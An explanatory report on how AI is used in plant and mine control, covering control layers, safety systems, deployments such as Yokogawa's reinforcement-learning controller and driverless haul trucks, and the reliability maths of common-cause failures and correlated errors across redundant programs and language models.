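# Advanced AI in manufacturing, mining and extraction: points of failure, fail-safe design and irreversible dependence

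## How mines and plants are controlled, and where AI enters

Mines, refineries, chemical plants and factories run on control systems, which measure a physical process and keep adjusting it. Most of this work has been automatic for decades. More recently, companies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of it, such as steering haul trucks, choosing the operating temperature of a process or planning maintenance. AI can save energy and keep people away from dangerous work. It can also bring together in one system decisions that were once made by many separate controllers and operators, and a company that has relied on it for years may no longer be able to run the site without the AI.

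Engineers call the hardware and software that monitor and drive physical equipment operational technology, as opposed to office computing. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes three ways to set up such a system. In an open loop, fixed settings determine the output. In a closed loop, the controller measures the output and corrects it. In manual mode, people control everything. Closed loops handle most routine control in a modern plant.

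### One temperature, from sensor to valve

In a stirred-tank reactor, for example, chemicals react and give off heat, which cooling water carries away. A sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to the cooling valve. If the target is 80 °C and the reading is 83 °C, a very simple controller might open the valve by 12 percentage points, 4 for each degree of error, then wait for the next reading and calculate again.

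Most industrial controllers refine this with two further terms. If e is the measured temperature minus the target, the valve position u is

u = u₀ + Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

where u₀ is the starting position and the three K values are settings that an engineer tunes. The first term after u₀ responds to the present error. The integral grows while an error persists, which removes small lasting offsets, and the last term responds to how fast the error is changing. This is PID control (proportional, integral, derivative). The controllers that hold a process at its targets in normal running make up the basic control system.

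A loop like this can lose control when the device it adjusts reaches its limit. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) simulates a reactor with three PID loops, which control temperature, liquid level and inlet flow. As deposits build up on the cooling surface, the temperature controller opens the cooling valve until it is fully open. After that, the controller cannot stop the temperature from rising. Feeding the reactor more slowly would reduce the heat it produces, but the temperature loop only moves the cooling valve, so a person or a higher-level program has to lower the target for the inlet flow.

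### The levels above the controller

The Purdue model is the usual way to describe what lies above. It sorts a company's equipment and networks into levels from 0 to 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partner agencies from six other countries, lists typical AI uses at each level.

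| Purdue level | What sits there | The reactor temperature at this level | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | The sensor reads 83 °C; the valve opens | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers | The controller compares 83 with 80 and calculates the valve position | Small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
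| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and supervisory programs for one unit | An operator or a program sets the target of 80 °C | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management, archives of process data | The archive stores the reading; schedulers plan the next batch | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Orders, finance, company planning | Demand and prices determine how much the reactor should make | Language models and agents for business processes, analysis of plant data |

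The levels also work at different speeds. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes an economic layer that picks production targets every few hours or days, a supervisory layer that implements them, and a regulatory layer of PID loops and similar controllers that acts within seconds. The supervisory layer usually runs model predictive control, in which a program uses a mathematical model of the plant to forecast the effects of possible adjustments. It picks the best sequence that respects the plant's limits, makes the first adjustment, and repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Machine learning can support any of these layers, or replace the economic optimiser or the predictive controller.

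Network design restricts which computers can reach the valve. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a computer at Level 4 cannot connect directly to anything at Levels 2, 1 or 0. In a plant that follows this advice, an AI service in the head office or in a supplier's cloud has no route to the reactor unless the company builds one.

Mines have the same levels spread over more ground. The crusher and the mill resemble a chemical plant, but trucks, pumps and conveyors may lie kilometres apart, and the links between them become part of the control system. Controlling some of the machines is also harder than holding a number steady. *Autonomous systems*, an opinion piece by Gamer and Isaksson of the automation company ABB, contrasts a motor controller, which has highly structured inputs and few possible actions, with a self-driving vehicle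 that has to recognise an obstruction, judge whether it is dangerous and change course. Learning methods are attractive for vehicles largely because engineers cannot write down every obstruction in advance.

### The safety system beside the hierarchy

Reactors that could injure people usually have a separate safety instrumented system, whose only task is to bring the process to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. The system has its own sensors, logic and valves. In the example, it might trip when its own thermometer reads 110 °C, then shut off the feed and open an emergency cooling line.

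The safety system is separate because the basic control system may itself cause the fault. If a faulty program raises the temperature target to 120 °C, the PID loop will heat the reactor towards 120 °C, but a separate safety system will still trip at 110 °C. According to NIST, engineers historically kept the two systems physically and logically separate, with no connection between them, but some modern products integrate them and let them exchange information. Such products must still meet IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. *From control loop to learning system*, a 2026 report for the process-industry trade fair ACHEMA, describes the same division in plants that use AI to optimise production, with the optimiser working within set limits and an independent layer enforcing them.

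A safety instrumented system responds only when a process crosses a threshold that engineers set for a hazard they had already identified. An AI error that spoils a month of product, wears out a pump or leaves a customer without supplies may never trigger it. According to NIST, these systems are typically used in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes. Driverless trucks rely on other protections, such as emergency braking.

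### What the word AI covers

Rule-based automation follows instructions that an engineer wrote, such as closing the inlet when the tank is full. Its behaviour can be complicated, but someone can read the rules and trace why a valve moved. CISA counts this as a type of AI that does not use machine learning, and includes ladder logic (the standard way to program industrial controllers) and a class of safety instrumented systems. By that definition, plants have used AI for decades, and most recent concerns about AI would extend to devices as simple as a float switch. The term is more useful if kept for the two newer kinds of system.

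A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation. It may read the same temperature and command the same valve as a PID controller, but it computes the command using numbers set by training, often many thousands of them. An engineer can test what the controller does but can rarely tell from those numbers why it does it. Its reliability also depends on how closely the plant's current conditions resemble those in its training. A new feedstock or a fouled cooling surface can take the plant outside those conditions.

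A large language model (LLM) produces text in response to text, and an LLM agent connects the model to tools so that its output can start actions. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), a review, finds that agents go beyond conventional automation by interpreting a task, arranging the steps to complete it and coordinating the services that carry them out. An operator could type that a pump is failing and receive a plan for rerouting the flow, whereas conventional automation could respond only if an engineer had foreseen the case.

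The same flexibility makes LLMs poor direct controllers. Vyas and colleagues point out that their output is partly random, and that they may invent component names, propose impossible actions or ignore a valve's limits. Their design therefore leaves the PID loops unchanged. When a fault occurs, the agent receives the plant's state and relevant engineering documents and proposes new targets. For the reactor, a separate program then tests the proposal on a simulation of the plant. If the simulated reactor recovers safely, the ordinary controllers receive the new targets. If not, the agent receives the reason for the rejection and tries again, and after a fixed number of failures a conventional fallback takes over. The paper supplies two simulated plants for testing this arrangement but reports no performance figures, so we don't yet know how well the check works in a real plant. The design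 puts an LLM at the supervisory level, whereas CISA wrote in late 2025 that LLMs are typically found at the business levels.

### How much authority the AI has

How much harm an error can do depends more on what happens to the software's output than on the type of software. It helps to think of the possibilities as a ladder.

1. The AI advises. It reports that the cooling surface is probably fouling, and an operator works out what to do. In a mine, it shows the operator where the underground vehicles are.
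2. The AI proposes an action and a person approves it. It recommends a lower inlet flow, and nothing changes until the operator accepts.
3. The AI sets targets for ordinary controllers. It lowers the inlet-flow target itself, and the PID loops move the valves.
4. The AI moves equipment directly. It positions the cooling valve or steers the truck.
5. The AI plans across sites. It divides production among several mines or plants and sends each its targets.

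Closed-loop AI control means that an AI system's output moves equipment without a person approving each action. It begins when the AI sets targets, because the PID loop then adjusts the equipment to meet them, whether they are good or bad. This is easy to miss when the AI only writes set points and doesn't operate valves directly, and its supplier may describe it as a layer on top of the existing controls. The basic control system usually keeps the risk tolerable by rejecting targets outside a fixed range. The design of Vyas and colleagues also belongs at this point on the ladder, even though its agent only "proposes", because a program gives the approval.

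Using AI to plan across sites lets it influence more operations without giving it more direct control over equipment. A person may well approve the plan, but a mistake in it can still affect every site at once, possibly without triggering an alarm at any of them.

Industry has its own scales of autonomy, most with levels from 0 to 5, but the same level can mean different things on different scales. For Gamer and Isaksson, Level 3 means that the system takes control in certain situations while people confirm its solutions or act as a fallback, as when machines drill an underground rock face and then charge it with explosives. A 2025 article from the automation supplier Yokogawa in the refining magazine PTQ uses Level 3 for applications that monitor equipment and advise workers, who make the decisions. This difference may partly explain a large gap between two results that ACHEMA reports. At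 a November 2025 meeting of NAMUR, an association of companies that use process automation, most participants placed their plants at Level 2. In a survey that the supplier Schneider Electric published in March 2026, 400 executives rated their organisations at 3.52 out of 5 on average. The two groups also differ, and both rated themselves.

*The autonomous industrial plant* (2020) argues that control-room work, field maintenance and production planning can each be at a different level of autonomy within one plant. It therefore makes more sense to ask what each AI system's output can change, and who or what can stop it, than to rate the whole plant with a single number.

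One boundary appears in both the ladder and ABB's scale. Gamer and Isaksson place it between their Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2 the human remains in active control at all times, while from Level 3 the human has at most a passive role. Once people stop making the routine decisions, their ability to take over needs separate attention.

### When a plant is critical

Governments tend to define critical industries by sector. NIST reproduces the US government's list of sixteen, which includes chemicals, energy and "critical manufacturing" but has no separate entry for mining. Sector is an imprecise guide to how critical a site is, since a chemical plant may make perfume and a mine may be the only source of an ore that a smelter was built to process. It matters more whether other people need the output, whether stocks are small and whether substitutes are slow to arrive.

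A rough calculation puts them together. If R is the number of days the plant is down, S the number of days until a substitute arrives and B the number of days that stocks will last, then customers go without for

shortage = the smaller of R and S, minus B (or zero, if that is negative).

The same failure can be a nuisance or an emergency depending on how much stock customers hold, which has nothing to do with the AI. Two invented examples show this. Suppose the system that directs a copper mine's trucks fails and the mine stops for 6 days, while ore from elsewhere would take 45 days to arrange. A smelter with 20 days of ore keeps running, but one with 2 days of ore stands idle for 4 days. Now suppose a factory that makes chlorine for drinking-water treatment shuts down for 30 days. If the waterworks it supplies hold 5 days of stock and another producer can deliver after 12 days, they go 7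 days without chlorine.

The calculation also assumes the substitute is still working. If the other chlorine producer uses the same control software and the same fault stops both factories, S rises from 12 days to however long the repair takes, and the shortage grows from 7 days to 25. Failures can also spread between sectors. NIST describes how losing a communications network used to supervise electricity transmission could cause a wide blackout, which could disrupt oil and gas production, refineries and water treatment.

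An AI system becomes critical when switching it off would stop the plant or make it unsafe. A critical plant can therefore have an AI system that isn't critical, such as an optimiser that operators can switch off with only a small loss of steam. Whether a site has come to depend critically on AI, and whether it can reverse that dependence, is determined by three things: what fails together when the AI or something it relies on fails, what the process does in the minutes and days after the failure, and whether the people on site can still remove the AI and run the process without it.

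## What AI controls in plants and mines today

Some industrial AI systems now have closed-loop control of valves or trucks, while others sold under similar names only advise the operator. Most published figures for both kinds come from companies that sell or use the systems, so it matters who reported a figure and what they compared it with.

### Training a controller for a distillation column

In early 2022 a learned controller ran part of a JSR chemical plant in Japan for 35 days, which Yokogawa (2022) and JSR called a world first. The controller uses an algorithm named FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018.

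The controller had to run a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. Two substances in this column boil at similar temperatures, which makes them hard to separate, and rain or snow can disrupt the process by suddenly cooling the outside air. According to Yokogawa, neither PID control nor model-based control could automate the job, so operators decided how far to open the valves and entered the values by hand. They had to hold the liquid at a level that kept the product within specification, while using as much waste heat as possible to save energy.

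FKDPP is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually comes to favour actions that lead to higher scores. It tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the score at one step and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later scores a little less weight. Engineers decide what earns a high score. An invented score for the column might be

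r = −(e² + w·s)

where e is the error in the liquid level, s is the steam used and w is the importance of saving steam. Suppose one valve position gives an error of 1 and uses 10 units of steam, while another gives an error of 3 and uses 8. If w is 2, the scores are −21 and −25, and the program learns to prefer the steadier level. If w is 5, they become −51 and −49, and it learns to save steam instead. A badly chosen w can therefore produce a controller that learns perfectly well and still runs the column badly.

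Trial and error becomes slow with many valves. Three valves with five possible movements each give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. The "factorial" part of FKDPP handles the valves separately, which leaves only 15 movements to assess. The algorithm also limits how much the controller's behaviour can change in each round of learning, so a few misleading trials can't undo everything it has learned. Its developers tested FKDPP on a set of water tanks in 2019 and on a simulated vinyl acetate plant in 2020 before taking it to JSR.

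Experimenting on the real column would have been dangerous, so the controller learned in a simulator that Yokogawa built from the plant's design information. The team then compared the controller's commands with past operating data, and checked in particular what it did when problems occurred. Next they gave it live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. After these checks, the team let it control the column through the plant's existing control system, Yokogawa's CENTUM VP.

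These checks can catch a controller that issues strange commands, but they can't fully show how the column will respond to the AI's commands. Past data, and live data collected while a person still controls the valves, record only what happened after an operator's decisions. The first complete test therefore began when the AI took over. For that stage, JSR kept its existing interlocks (mechanisms that block an action unless certain conditions hold) and other safety functions, and the team planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

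The trial lasted 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February. Yokogawa reports that the products met their standards and that "basically, no human intervention was required", though operators may still have stepped in occasionally. The controller coped with several weeks of winter weather, but the trial was far too short to reveal faults that appear once in several years.

The controller went on to run the column for almost a year, according to Rubber Journal Asia's *Eneos applies Yokogawa’s AI control at chemical plant*. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials, the successor to JSR's synthetic rubber business, had formally adopted it. Jotup's *In a World First, Yokogawa’s Autonomous Control AI Is Officially Adopted*, a repost of that announcement, reports the best-known result, that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were both 40% lower than under manual control. A large saving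 is plausible because operators often use extra steam to make sure the product meets its specification. But the comparison is with manual control of one column, and a column that already has a good automatic controller would probably gain less.

### From one column to a standard product

Yokogawa began selling FKDPP in February 2023. Oil Review Middle East's *Yokogawa unveils autonomous control AI service for use with edge controllers* describes packaged software for small industrial computers near the equipment, with optional consulting and training. In October 2025 Yokogawa announced a larger installation, in which several AI agents help run a gas plant for the Saudi oil company Aramco.

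The agents control the acid gas removal unit at the Fadhili plant. Natural gas often contains hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, which the unit absorbs in a solution of chemicals called amines. Steam then heats the solution to drive these gases out so that the plant can reuse it. Circulating less solution saves steam and pumping power, but circulating too little leaves the natural gas contaminated. The best circulation rate changes with the composition of the incoming gas and the weather.

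Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the agents have cut amine and steam consumption by 10–15% and power consumption by about 5%. It calls these results preliminary and does not say who measured them. Yokogawa again started with a simulator, then introduced the agents one part of the unit at a time and connected them to the plant's control system, leaving its safety functions and interlocks in place.

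FKDPP doesn't need anyone to write the plant's equations into the controller, but it learned from a detailed simulator, which is itself a model of the plant. The article's claim that it finds control strategies "without predefined models" is therefore true only in a limited sense. If the simulator represents a heat exchanger wrongly, the controller may learn the wrong response. Yokogawa (2025) defines autonomous control AI more cautiously, claiming only that such a system can respond "to a certain extent" to situations it has not experienced.

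AI control has since become part of the company's main product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a press release in Japanese, announces that the CENTUM control system will include AI functions as standard from version R7.02, which goes on sale on 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article written by AI agents and published without human review, describes an AI control block that runs on the same industrial computer as the PID loops and that operators follow from their usual screens. A second function, AI Estimation, uses temperatures, pressures and flows to estimate quantities that are hard to measure directly, such as concentration.

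According to Le Fil IA, Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. Existing customers may now be able to use AI control without a separate integration project, but many will have no use for it, and those that do will still have to train a controller on a simulator of their own process and evaluate it. According to the same article, the column in the 2022 trial purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and the AI controlled two of its valves. The production team there reportedly says it can stop the AI and return to normal operation. For this column, normal operation used to mean skilled operators setting the valves by hand, so this option depends on their still being able to do that.

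### Control rooms where people still decide

The American automation company Honeywell uses the phrase "autonomous control room" for its Experion Cognition system. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live demonstration at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The system monitors the plant for abnormal situations, recommends responses and makes some decisions automatically. Its role is much broader than that of FKDPP, which does one difficult task continuously. Experion Cognition is meant to take over part of an operator's job of noticing problems and working out what to do.

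Honeywell's head of process automation says the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production". According to the same announcement, the installation is a proof of concept with "potential" to make the plant more efficient, and Borouge plans further work to demonstrate that potential before deciding how widely to use the system. Borouge's chief operating officer calls it the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations, although the trial at JSR took place four years earlier. Both companies can claim a first because JSR's claim is about control of a column and Borouge's is about control-room work.

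Honeywell also sells a product that advises operators more than it controls equipment. Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant* reports that the assistant predicted alarms 5–10 minutes in advance during pilots with companies including Chevron and TotalEnergies. That could give an operator time to act before a pump trips. The assistant's value also depends on how many alarms it misses and how often it gives false warnings, since operators tend to ignore a system that is often wrong.

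Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, reports that the German chemical company Evonik uses AI models to recommend operating conditions at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Its engineers ran more than a million simulations in advance and trained the models on the results, combining AI with equations for heat and chemical reactions. When the feedstock changes, the models can recommend new settings within seconds. Operators review each recommendation before they adjust the plant.

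In one process, which separates 1-butene from similar chemicals, average daily steam consumption fell by 6% after Evonik introduced a dashboard with these recommendations in late 2024. Evonik's researchers published the method and the result in a journal. Differences in weather, feedstock or production before and after the dashboard's introduction could explain some of the drop. Evonik is now developing a way to send the models' results to the control system automatically. If it doesn't keep an approval step, the models will move from advice to closed-loop control.

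| Deployment | What the AI does | Place on the ladder of authority | Reported result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Japan | Sets valves on a distillation column | Moves equipment | 40% less steam than manual control | Yokogawa, in the text that Jotup reposted |
| Fadhili, Saudi Arabia | Controls acid gas removal | Closed-loop control | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Engineer Live, measurer not named |
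| Borouge, Abu Dhabi | Recommends responses and takes some decisions | Partly closed-loop, as a proof of concept | "Potential" for higher efficiency | Honeywell and Borouge, in Hydrocarbon Processing |
| Honeywell assistant, pilot sites | Predicts alarms and gives guidance | Advises | Warnings 5–10 minutes ahead | Express Computer |
| Evonik, Germany and Belgium | Recommends operating conditions | Proposes, and a person decides | 6% less steam in one process | Evonik's researchers, as Chemical Processing reports |

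### Factories, with and without lights

In a factory, a system that only estimates something can end up controlling a machine. Chip plants polish thin films off silicon wafers, and the polishing pad wears down with use. Suppose a machine has to remove 100 nanometres and its program assumes a rate of 2.0 nanometres per second, so it polishes for 50 seconds. If a measurement then shows that only 96 nanometres are gone, the true rate was 1.92. The program might move its estimate halfway, to 1.96, and polish the next wafer for about 51 seconds. Engineers call this run-to-run control, and it doesn't require machine learning.

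But measuring every wafer takes time, so a plant can train a model to estimate the result from the machine's sensor data. If the model estimates 96 nanometres when the machine really removed 100, the program will make the same correction, and the machine will remove 102 from the next wafer. The model's error therefore affects the product, even though the model doesn't control the machine directly. A chemical plant would face the same problem if it connected the output of a function like AI Estimation to a controller.

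Unlit factories, which need no lights because they can run without people, are often presented as the most advanced form of industrial AI. The best-known example belongs to the Japanese robot maker FANUC, whose robots have been building other robots since 2001. Press reports have long repeated that the factory can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. That figure is hard to interpret without details of how often the factory runs that long and what people do between runs.

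Even if the claim is accurate, it shows how long people can stay away, not how much the factory relies on AI. A robot can repeat programmed movements for weeks if every part arrives in the right place, and FANUC's factory opened long before most of the recent progress in machine learning. A factory that runs unattended may therefore use less AI than a chemical plant with a fully staffed control room.

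### How driverless mines work

Komatsu, a Japanese maker of mining equipment, put driverless haul trucks into commercial service in 2008 at a copper mine in Chile. An autonomous haulage system connects its trucks by radio to a central computer, which holds a detailed map of the mine's roads, loading areas and dumps.

The computer's first job is dispatching, or deciding which truck goes where. If an excavator takes 3 minutes to load a truck and a full trip, including loading, takes 24 minutes, eight trucks will keep the excavator busy. With seven trucks, the excavator is idle for 3 minutes in every 24, and a ninth truck would mostly add to the queue. The dispatch program sends each truck to its next destination and updates its plan when an excavator moves or a truck breaks down.

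Each truck works out its position from satellite signals. A receiver at a known point in the mine helps correct errors in those signals, and sensors on the truck track its speed and turning. The truck then follows a route on the map. To prevent collisions, the computer reserves a stretch of road for one truck and keeps other driverless trucks out until it has passed. Vehicles with drivers transmit their positions, so the system can keep trucks away from them too. Radar or laser scanners on each truck scan for obstacles that aren't on the map, and the truck stops if they detect one or if it loses its radio connection for too long.

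Autonomous haulage systems rely mostly on maps, written rules and conventional optimisation. Machine learning is more useful for interpreting what the sensors detect, for example to tell a rock from a cloud of dust. The systems steer very large vehicles without human approval, but the learned part may be small. A good safety record for such a system is therefore evidence that automation can be safe in a mapped and restricted area, but much weaker evidence that learned controllers are safe in general.

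By the mid-2020s, Komatsu and its American competitor Caterpillar had each supplied several hundred driverless trucks, by their own counts, which may include trucks that have since been retired. Roy Hill, an iron-ore mine in Western Australia, converted trucks from both Caterpillar and Hitachi to run on one system from another supplier. In China, companies such as EACON and CiDi have automated trucks for open-pit mines, and in May 2025 the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia put 100 driverless electric trucks into service together.

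### The safety case and the collisions

A haul truck can weigh several hundred tonnes when loaded, and its driver may spend a 12-hour shift on the same few roads. Drivers get tired, and a truck can roll over or go over the edge of a dump. The US mine safety regulator has long listed accidents with vehicles and conveyors among the main causes of death in mining. Automation takes the driver out of the truck, which protects people more reliably than asking them to stay alert. Underground, remote and automatic machines can keep workers away from the rock face, where drilling and charging put them close to explosives and unstable rock.

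An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose drivers at a mine spend 600,000 hours a year in trucks, with 1 serious injury per million hours, and other people spend 100,000 hours near the trucks, with 2 per million. The mine should expect 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 serious injuries a year. Automation removes the drivers but requires more technicians, so the other group now spends 120,000 hours near the trucks. If its injury rate stays at 2 per million, the mine should expect 0.24 serious injuries a year. That rate would have to more than triple, to about 6.7 per million, for the mine to be as dangerous as it was before automation.

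Rio Tinto, which runs one of the largest driverless fleets in Western Australia, said in 2018 that no injuries had been attributable to its autonomous trucks since it began using them ten years earlier. That long record is encouraging, although the company itself decided which injuries were attributable to the trucks. One year without serious injuries at one mine would prove little, because a mine that averages 0.8 serious injuries a year would have none in about 45% of years even if automation had changed nothing. Regulators' figures that combine many mines are more useful, provided they separate automated sites from others and cover technicians and drivers of smaller vehicles as well as the people who used to drive the trucks.

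Driverless trucks have also crashed. In 2014, a driver turned a water truck into the path of an autonomous haul truck at a junction in a Western Australian iron-ore mine. The haul truck detected the water truck and braked but could not stop in time. The state's mine safety regulator noted that the driver was unaware of the haul truck's route and that there were weaknesses in how the mine managed changes to roads in the control system. Better obstacle detection alone would not have fixed either problem, because the route set in the system differed from the one the driver expected.

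Two collisions in Western Australia in early 2019 involved only driverless trucks. In one, at the Christmas Creek mine, a truck hit another that was parked. The mine's owner, Fortescue, said the contact happened at low speed and the autonomous system had not failed, while press reports mentioned a loss of the wireless connection. The accounts may be compatible if "the autonomous system" means only the software on the trucks.

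The other collision happened at BHP's Jimblebar mine after heavy rain. A truck that moves at speed v, takes t seconds to begin braking and then slows at a rate a needs a distance of

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a delay of 1 second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, that is about 62 metres. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the distance grows to 110 metres. A human driver might notice the mud and slow down. A haulage system needs a sensor, a rule or a supervisor to reduce the speed limit, and if the system still assumes a dry road, it will leave too little space in front of every truck in the fleet at once.

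## Single points of failure and failures with a common cause

One wrong number in one program can make every truck in a driverless fleet leave too little room to stop on a wet road, even if each truck's brakes, computers and obstacle sensors work perfectly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components that people had assumed were independent.

A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops or endangers the whole system. In a mine, it could be the computer that dispatches the trucks. An ordinary breakdown, such as a burst tyre, stops one truck while the others keep working. In a cascade, one failure causes the next. If a crusher jams, loaded trucks queue in front of it until they block the road, and then the excavators stop because no empty trucks can reach them.

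These problems need different remedies. A spare truck makes up for a burst tyre, and a second dispatch computer can remove a single point of failure. An alternative place to dump the ore can stop a cascade, which usually takes time to spread. Spares do much less against a common cause. If the second dispatch computer runs the same software and faulty map, it will send the trucks down the same wrong road.

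### One dispatcher for 78 trucks

Suppose a mine owns 78 driverless trucks, and each is out of service 10% of the time, independently of the others. On average, about 70 are working. The number rarely falls far below that, because many trucks would have to be out at once. The mine has fewer than 63 working trucks about 0.4% of the time and fewer than 60 about 0.02% of the time. The chance that all 78 are out together is 0.1 to the 78th power, which is effectively zero.

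If every truck needs the same dispatch system, and that system works 99.9% of the time, all the trucks stop for about 8.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

On average, the mine loses 10% of its truck hours to breakdowns and only another 0.1% to dispatcher outages. The mine can prepare for breakdowns by owning a few more trucks than it needs, but extra trucks are useless when the dispatcher is down.

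The 99.9% figure also does not specify how long each stoppage lasts. It could mean a minute and a half every day, 8.8 hours once a year, or 88 hours once every ten years. A smelter with two days of ore in stock would keep running through either of the first two, but would stand idle for 40 hours in the third.

### What a second channel is worth

Protective systems often have two channels, each with its own sensor and logic, and either channel can shut the process down. Suppose each channel has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, meaning it fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the channels fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

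Some failures will have a shared cause, though, such as a batch of faulty sensors or a technician who makes the same mistake on both. A common way to allow for this is to assume that a fraction β of each channel's failures disables both channels. If p is the failure probability of one channel, the probability that both fail is

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 10%, P is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about once in 925 demands. Although only 10% of failures are shared, this is almost eleven times the 0.0001 obtained by simply multiplying the two failure probabilities.

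| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels fail together | Three channels fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | once in 10,000 demands | once in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | once in 5,050 | once in 9,900 |
| 10% | once in 925 | once in 999 |
| 50% | once in 199 | once in 200 |
| 100% | once in 100 | once in 100 |

If 10% of failures disable all channels at once, a third channel adds almost no reliability. Reducing that share to 1% would help far more. These percentages are illustrative, and a real plant would have to estimate its own.

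The fraction of failures that are shared can be very high if both channels run the same AI model. Suppose that 0.004 of the 0.01 comes from hardware faults, such as broken cables and dead power supplies, and 0.006 comes from the model's mistakes. Two copies of the model that receive nearly the same readings will make nearly the same mistakes, so the probability that both channels fail is about 0.006 + 0.004² = 0.006016, or once in 166 demands. The second channel protects the plant from hardware faults but not from the model's mistakes. Better hardware would make each channel more reliable but raise the fraction of the remaining failures that are shared.

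Small differences between the channels can help in borderline cases. If one thermometer reads 109.8 °C and the other 110.1 °C, one copy of the model might shut the reactor down while the other does nothing. Asking an LLM the same question several times and taking the majority answer can also remove some random errors. Neither helps much when the model has never encountered a fouled cooling surface and consistently misreads it.

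### Twenty-seven programs for one task

One solution is N-version programming, in which a separate team writes the software for each channel and the system usually takes a majority vote of the outputs. This works best if the teams make different mistakes.

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently, and reported the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

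Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. Given their failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times if they had failed independently. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

The overlap in failures varied widely between pairs of programs. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from California failed all of those tests too. The Californian program failed only 936 of the million tests, so less than one shared failure would be expected by chance. Other pairs were close to independent. A Virginian program with 1,149 failures and a Californian one with 1,368 failed together on just 3 tests, compared with about 1.6 expected by chance. A second team's program can therefore provide almost the full benefit of redundancy or almost none.

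About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found were in two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, but the results can differ when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. Some parts of a problem seem to be hard for everyone. Learned controllers may also share faults, because a condition that is rare in one company's operating data is probably rare in another's.

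The programs were short, from 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer among them also produced several shared faults. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. They said it meant that an N-version system may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that the method was useless. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

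Cost used to be the other main obstacle to writing many versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that LLMs have made programs much cheaper to write, so people have begun experimenting with this again. But if one LLM writes all the versions, they may share the same faults.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A plant could also use models from different suppliers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined how much variety this provides, using the answers of more than 350 LLMs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

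These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong and don't show how often that happens, so they aren't the shared fraction β in the formula above. They are useful for judging a system that raises an alarm when two models disagree. On the first set of questions, such a system would miss about 60% of the cases in which both models were wrong.

More accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. On the first set, a pair's agreement was about 2 percentage points higher if both models came from the same company. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement rose by about 14 points, to roughly 74%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A buyer who used both suppliers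 to avoid shared errors would have gained very little protection.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer. An error in the answer key would produce this pattern, so the key may be wrong for some of the 160.

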